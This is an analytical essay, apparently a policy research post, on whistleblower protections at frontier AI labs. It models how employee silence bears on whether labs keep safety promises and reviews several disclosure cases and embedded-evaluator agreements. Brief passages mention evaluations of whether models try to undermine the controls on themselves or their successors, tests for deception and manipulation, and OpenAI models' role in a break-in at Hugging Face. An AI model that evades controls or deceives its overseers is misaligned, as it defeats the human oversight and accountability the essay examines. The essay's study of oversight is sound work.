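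A more systematic survey would cover staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To check that anonymous respondents work there, AIWI plans to recruit through verified channels, ask questions only an insider could answer and monitor metadata on how people complete the form. This monitoring may deter the most frightened employees, whose answers would be the most useful.

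Better evidence that the cost of losing a job affects reporting comes from other industries. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income employees lose if they are fired. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The rise in violations suggests that at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, which fits the explanation that fear had kept people quiet.

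Unemployment benefits would replace little of a frontier-lab researcher's pay. California has long capped them at $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total. That is just over 2% of the $500,000 in lost pay in the hypothetical case. A contractor paid by the hour to test models might benefit more.

### Staff who can afford to speak

Many AI staff speak openly despite these pressures. Hundreds signed the July 2026 petition by name, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks voiced their fears publicly while leading teams at Anthropic. However, they were all sharing opinions rather than confidential evidence.

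Some staff are also rich enough to leave whenever they like, hire a good lawyer and never need to work again. More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of equity in the sale that closed in October 2025, according to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026). About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, or $2.25 billion together. If about 525 others took part, they received an average of roughly $8.3 million each before tax.

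But OpenAI had thousands of employees, so most sold nothing in that sale. Those who reached the limit may still have had a great deal of unsold equity to protect, and the money they made wouldn't renew a visa. Wealth probably gives senior researchers more freedom to resign, but a recently hired tester with student debt is probably about as exposed as before.

### Remedies and their adoption

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

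| Pressure | Remedy | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vested equity | A guarantee in contracts or law | OpenAI has promised not to cancel it; Anthropic says it never tied it to silence; no US AI law expressly protects it |
| Exclusion from share sales | Equal access for former staff | Partly, at OpenAI |
| Loss of pay and unvested equity | Compensation or rewards | New York allows claims for lost pay; the federal bill would double it; no reward programme for AI dangers in general |
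| Legal fees | Recovery of fees, or a legal fund | Winners can recover fees in California and New York; no public fund found |
| Private arbitration | A ban on forcing staff to use it | In force for sexual harassment and Sarbanes-Oxley claims; proposed for AI |
| Loss of a visa | More time to stay and work | Only for reports about breaches of H-1B rules |

A legal fund would help employees get advice before deciding whether to report. Recovering legal fees after winning a case does not help those who are too afraid to start one. The former OpenAI employees behind the 2024 letter had free help from Lawrence Lessig, but a junior tester cannot count on that.

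AIWI also proposes making retaliation easier to prove. If a company punished an employee within 90 days of a report, a court would presume that the report was the reason unless the company showed otherwise. A company could avoid this presumption by waiting until the 90 days had passed, but the employee could still try to prove that the report had contributed to the punishment.

AIWI also wants the federal bill to protect immigration status. A ban on withdrawing visa sponsorship as punishment would help employees who keep their jobs. It would do less for a dismissed researcher, because the 60-day grace period starts when the job ends, whether or not the lab withdraws sponsorship. Congress could let that researcher stay and work elsewhere until the complaint is settled. Immigration law already provides for something similar when H-1B workers report that an employer has broken the visa programme's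 rules.

A lab could reduce the risk without waiting for Congress. It could promise that if it dismisses someone who has recently reported a danger, it will keep them on the payroll for three months while an outside lawyer reviews the decision. Their shares would continue to vest during that time. A foreign researcher would have about five months to find a new sponsor, because the immigration service normally counts the 60-day grace period from the last day of paid employment. No frontier lab is publicly known to have made this promise.

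## Whether insider warnings can verify a lab's safety promises

A safety commitment means more to outsiders if they can find out when a lab breaks it. One argument for making the right to warn a condition of a lab's legitimacy is that it would let them do so:

1. Outsiders cannot see most breaches of a lab's safety commitments.
2. The lab's staff can see them.
3. Staff with good protection against retaliation would report the breaches they see.
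4. So if a lab protects its staff and nobody reports a breach, the lab is probably keeping its commitments.

If employees' silence is evidence only when they can safely speak up, a lab that refuses to protect them cannot cite their silence as evidence that it follows its published policies. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* makes a weaker claim, that without effective government oversight, the public has few people other than a lab's current and former employees to hold it to account. It does not argue that silence shows a lab is behaving well.

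### What outsiders and staff can see

Outsiders can check some commitments without insiders' help. If a lab promises to publish a safety report with every new model, anyone can see when it releases a model without one. But they usually can't tell whether the lab ran the tests as the report describes. In July 2024 Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Washington Post that "we have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

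Employees at a large lab see more than outsiders do, but none of them sees everything. An engineer who builds the billing system may know no more than the public about a skipped test of whether a model could help someone build weapons. Labs also have good reason to restrict access to model weights and dangerous test results, since each person with access could leak or steal them. These restrictions also leave fewer employees able to notice a broken promise, so a lab with excellent security may be harder for its own staff to check.

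Protection makes employees more likely to report a breach but doesn't guarantee that they will. An employee may think the breach is trivial, expect a manager to correct it, or assume that a colleague has already reported it. They may also fear losing friends at work, which no law can prevent. The more useful questions are therefore how likely each witness is to report and how much outsiders can learn when nobody does.

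### How much silence tells outsiders

Suppose *n* people know about a breach, and each reports it with probability *q*, whatever the others do. Each person stays quiet with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them stay quiet with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each witness has a 5% chance of reporting, 20 witnesses give a 64% chance that somebody does. Three witnesses give only 14%.

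Suppose outsiders start with a 30% suspicion that a lab has broken a particular promise, and that nobody reports a breach that didn't happen. Out of 100 such promises, labs break 30. If each breach has 20 witnesses, somebody reports about 19 of them, leaving 11 hidden breaches among the 81 promises with no report. Silence should therefore lower outsiders' suspicion from 30% to about 13%. With three witnesses, somebody reports only about four breaches, which leaves 26 hidden among 96 promises, so after silence the suspicion should still be about 27%.

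| Chance that each witness reports | Chance of a report, 3 witnesses | Chance of a breach after silence, 3 witnesses | Chance of a report, 20 witnesses | Chance of a breach after silence, 20 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 29% | 18% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 27% | 64% | 13% |
| 20% | 49% | 18% | 99% | 0.5% |

Nobody has measured how likely AI staff are to report a breach, so these figures are only illustrative. If a right to warn raised each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 20%, silence from 20 witnesses would be very reassuring, but outsiders would still have a fair amount of doubt if there were only three witnesses.

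The risk of being reported could also stop managers from breaking the promise. If skipping a test would save a lab $10 million and exposure would cost it $50 million, then with three witnesses the expected cost of exposure is 14% of $50 million, or $7 million, and a manager who cared only about money would skip the test. With 20 witnesses, the expected cost is $32 million, and the same manager would run the test.

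False alarms make reports less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody wrongly accuses a lab that has kept its promise. A report from a group of 20 potential witnesses then raises the chance of a breach from 30% to 73%. A report from a group of three raises it only to 38%, because so small a group would report few real breaches. In either case, someone needs to check the lab's records before treating the accusation as true.

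The model also assumes that outsiders hear about every report. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn the Attorney General but not those who warn a newspaper, and the Attorney General may never make a warning public. If the public learned about only half of reported breaches, silence from 20 witnesses would lower the chance of a breach to 23% instead of 13%.

### Shared fear and restricted information

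People at the same lab don't decide independently whether to warn, because they have the same managers and hear the same rumours. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues at OpenAI afraid to do things that had been a normal part of the job.

Suppose that half the time a recent dismissal has frightened everyone into silence, and the other half of the time each witness has a 10% chance of reporting. Each witness's average chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 witnesses reports falls from 64% to 44%, and silence lowers the chance of a breach only to 19%. Adding witnesses can never raise the chance of a report above 50%, because half the time nobody will speak.

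The number of witnesses can also fall. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) relays a former researcher's estimate that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 30 to about 16. If all of them knew about a breach and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report would fall from 79% to 56%. The true figures would be lower, because they are unlikely to all know. Former employees can still speak, but usually only about what happened while they were there.

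A lab that wants to hide a breach can choose who finds out. If it tells only three people, all of whom supported the breach and would be in trouble if it became public, they are much less likely to report it than three randomly chosen employees. A list of everyone entitled to see a test result would help, because an outsider could at least learn whether the lab had shortened the list just before the test.

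### Why intimidation can make silence misleading

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a problem that better anonymity alone cannot solve. Applied to AI, a regulator might rely on a safety tester to report whether a lab is misbehaving. The regulator cannot verify the report before acting on it, and the lab can threaten to punish the tester if the regulator intervenes.

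Suppose the regulator inspects the lab only when the tester reports a breach. Even if the report is anonymous, the lab can infer from an inspection that somebody reported it. If only one tester knew about the breach, the lab knows whom to punish. The tester can foresee this and stays quiet. Without a report, the regulator doesn't inspect and the lab never has to punish anyone, so to an outsider it looks the same as a lab that has kept all its promises.

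A regulator can weaken a lab's threat to punish employees who report it by making inspections less informative to the lab. For example, it could inspect after every report and also visit some labs at random. If testers report in 10 cases out of 100 and the regulator inspects 40% of the other 90, it will make 10 inspections after a report and 36 without one. An inspected lab can then infer only a 22% chance that somebody reported it. If it retaliated, it would usually punish a loyal employee, which makes the threat less attractive to carry out and less frightening.

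With random visits, the regulator spends much of its time on labs nobody has complained about. The visits also don't protect a tester whom managers can identify in another way, such as from an argument in a meeting. But the analysis gives another reason not to judge a reporting system by how few complaints it receives, since a lab's threats may be keeping employees from complaining.

### Three promises that insiders checked

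#### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later both its leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. On May 21, 2024, Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen anonymous sources said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

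Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, had already written publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources agreed with Leike that the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while one thought it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Six people and a named executive make a strong case that the team was short of computing power.

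Exactly when OpenAI broke the promise is harder to establish, because nobody had told the team how to measure the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it might have meant to give the team 20 units a year, or 20 units in total over four years. It might have planned to split that total evenly, or to give one or two units a year at first and most of the total in the last year. Under the last of these plans, a team that had received very little by May 2024 was still on schedule, at least until OpenAI disbanded it.

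The team had about 25 members when it closed, so six sources is a lot, although some of them may have worked elsewhere in the company. The sources wanted anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. They spoke after the team had closed, when it could no longer benefit from the chips.

#### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft has described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, whose processes date from 2021. The board is supposed to review powerful models that meet certain thresholds before they are first released or used in another product. In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had been told Microsoft did not get the board's approval for the test, according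 to an article the NZ Herald reprinted. He said the board later learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop a wider release.

A Microsoft spokesperson denied this, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Outsiders had noticed the tests by February 2023, as Semafor reported, but Microsoft said then that the tests had used earlier models. People in India who saw a chatbot behaving oddly couldn't tell which model it used or whether a safety board had approved it.

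In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team from 2021 to 2024, testified in Elon Musk's case against the company. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026), she said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. Her testimony makes Kokotajlo's account considerably more believable, since he relied on what others told him and she was speaking in court. But the board's records would be better evidence than either account, and the public did not hear even Kokotajlo's until at least 17 months after the tests began.

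#### Hurried tests of GPT-4o

In summer 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. A year later, a Washington Post article in the Sun Journal reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024. Three people spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

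This time a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the main fact, that testing had taken one week, and agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed". He thought a week was enough. His team had rehearsed the tests in advance, booked human evaluators in several cities, and agreed with executives to launch an earlier version of the model if the results were alarming. It had also warned the advisers who would review the results that they would have little time. A company spokeswoman said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but would allow more time in future.

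Everyone agreed that the tests took a week, but not on whether OpenAI had broken its promise to test rigorously. A week of testing could count as rigorous if it was well prepared, and many of the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. If OpenAI had promised at least three weeks of testing, the admission that it took one would have shown that the company broke its promise.

#### What the three cases have in common

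In all three cases, insiders revealed something outsiders could not have found out alone. The insiders had little legal protection, so a lab can still get caught even if its employees have no right to warn. But each account appeared after the decision it concerned, and most of the sources were anonymous, which made them harder for readers to judge.

We also cannot infer from the three successful disclosures how often employees know about a breach and keep quiet, because in each case someone spoke up. Economists estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, and there is no comparable estimate for broken promises at AI labs.

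### The Hugging Face disclosure

In July 2026 the public learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. Koch and two co-authors write that OpenAI disclosed its models' role only after that announcement. OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded to criticism of such delays by saying "we have not been as fast as we would have liked".

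No OpenAI employee is publicly known to have warned about the break-in before Hugging Face did. Staff may have had good reasons to wait, such as expecting the company to announce it within days or worrying that early publicity would help other attackers before the victim had repaired its systems. Perhaps only a few people at OpenAI knew.

The case is a problem for the verification argument in two ways. Outsiders did see the breach, because it affected a company with its own security staff and strong reasons to disclose it. And insiders probably had too little time to help much. Suppose each of 20 witnesses has a 5% chance of reporting something within a year. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, the probability that any of them reports it within two weeks is only about 4%. A right to warn is much more useful when a lab breaks a promise for months than when it needs to disclose an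 incident the same day.

Insiders may still have a lot to add after an incident becomes public, such as whether a manager had ignored an earlier alert or whether the company had known about the problem for longer than it admitted. The victim's records would not normally show either.

### Which promises staff can check

A lab's wording can make a promise easier or harder to check. The table sorts five kinds of safety commitment by what an employee could observe.

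| Commitment | Who might notice a breach | What they could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a named test before each release | Testers and the managers who approve the release | That there is no result | Few people may know |
| Give safety research a share of computing power | The research team and whoever allocates chips | Budgets and refused requests | The lab must say how it measures the share |
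| Protect model weights from theft | Security staff and some engineers | An insecure account or an ignored alert | The details could help an attacker |
| Test "rigorously" or put safety first | Many employees | Short schedules and colleagues' opinions | People disagree about what counts as a breach |
| Pause if a model becomes too dangerous | Nobody until the danger arises, then engineers and senior managers | Whether training continued | Few people may know whether the model crossed the threshold |

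Insiders can most easily verify a promise to run a particular test. If a lab promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and record the result before release, an employee can simply ask whether it did, and a director or regulator can check the answer in an afternoon. Requiring the lab to circulate the result to 20 people instead of three would be better still. They wouldn't need to see the dangerous test questions to know that the test had taken place.

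Security promises are harder to verify through insider warnings. An engineer who finds that a former contractor can still reach a server should not disclose this publicly while the account is open. A confidential report to a regulator is safer, but the public's only evidence may then be a statement that somebody has fixed a problem. Employees also cannot report a theft that nobody has detected. A lack of warnings about security is therefore weaker evidence that a lab is keeping its promises than a lack of warnings about tests, even if no employee is afraid to speak up.

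Insider warnings can't settle whether a lab has kept a vague promise. Hundreds of employees may know that a launch was rushed, and many may say so, but the company can still reply that its process was rigorous. More protection for staff would produce more complaints without resolving the dispute. A lab that wants outsiders to believe it should replace words like "rigorous" with a number, such as a minimum of 15 working days for testing.

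#### Promises about the future

If a lab promises to pause when a danger arises, it cannot break that promise before then. An employee who thinks that executives will ignore the promise can report only an opinion. At most, the employee might reveal that the lab has not prepared to pause, for example because nobody has the authority to stop a training run at night.

The Hugging Face break-in raised this question in practice. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to AI safety experts, the models involved may have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to temporarily pause their development. Many engineers could see whether training had stopped, but far fewer could say whether the models had crossed the company's threshold, which may have depended on a judgement by a small group of senior people. OpenAI paused some training that August, but that does not show whether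 its policy had required a pause in July.

A lab could let more of its staff check a promise to pause by agreeing in advance which test result would trigger the pause and who would decide whether a model had reached it. It could also tell the engineers who run its chips as soon as anyone invokes the rule. Those engineers could then recognise a broken promise, which they cannot do if the decision is recorded only in an executive's notes.

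### Independent evaluators inside the labs

A lab could let an outside organisation examine its models, records or practices. Such an independent evaluator could check the lab's promises without waiting for a worried employee to speak. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually arrived too late, examining the finished model shortly before release. Apollo says such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model, and testing the model cannot reveal those procedures. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but the argument doesn't depend on who does it.

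On September 12, 2026, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had such access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. In November OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for each group's scope, conversations with employees, disputes and publication. The groups can publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

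Two of the agreements show how limited the first phase is. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Neither group's stated task is to find out whether OpenAI keeps its promises about security or computing power.

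AI safety researchers complained that OpenAI's programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it did not amount to employee-level access, although he thought it plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. He also praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. Both the criticism and the praise seem fair, because six weeks of real access is better than none, but an employee can also notice promises broken after those six weeks.

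#### What evaluators and employees can do for each other

Evaluators have some clear advantages over employees. They don't lose their salary or visa if the lab dislikes their conclusions, and they can compare one lab with another. An evaluator who has examined the records can also report to outsiders that a test took place, whereas an employee's silence is at most indirect evidence that it did.

Outside evaluators depend on the lab for access, so an evaluator that wants to return has some reason to soften its criticism. Apollo has reduced this problem by securing the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. For example, if OpenAI refused to show Apollo a set of records, readers should be able to learn of the refusal.

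Evaluators also need to know what to ask for. An evaluator who has never heard of a cancelled test won't request the result, but an employee may come across the test by accident. The METR and Redwood investigators saw internal records about the Hugging Face break-in, but they described their investigation as "brief" in their report, as NPR noted. In a short investigation, someone who knows where the important file is could save investigators days by telling them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that close communication with outside investigators was essential for building trust, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak after he had served as METR's technical contact. Whatever the reason, an employee who remembers his dismissal may now answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible.

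An evaluator can in turn protect employees by routinely requesting every test record, so that a request wouldn't reveal that someone had complained. Random inspections hide complaints in the same way in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

Employee warnings and evaluations are most useful together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three employees give a 14% chance of revealing a breach, and an evaluator independently has a 50% chance of finding it. Together they have a 57% chance. But if the evaluator gets its information from the same three frightened employees, the combined chance could be much closer to 50%.

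### Lessons from research on AI treaties

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's compliance with AI agreements. Three use security features built into AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including through whistleblower programmes. An engineer might reveal a secret training run that a government hid by tampering with the devices, and the devices might detect a run that engineers are too scared to report. Much of the technology does not exist yet or still needs serious testing, which makes the human approaches more valuable in the meantime.

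The proposal for staff to regularly visit a secure building run by inspectors addresses both numbers in the model. Each witness should be more willing to speak, and the company would find it harder to reduce the number of witnesses who can reach the inspectors. A lab could adopt a modest version by letting an evaluator pick ten employees at random each month to talk to privately.

These methods work best when a project needs many people. The signatories of the July 2026 petition expected labs to automate much of their research, perhaps soon. If AI systems take over the work of a 20-person testing team and only three people remain to supervise them, the chance that someone reports a skipped test falls from 64% to 14% in the model, even if each of the three is as willing to speak up as before.
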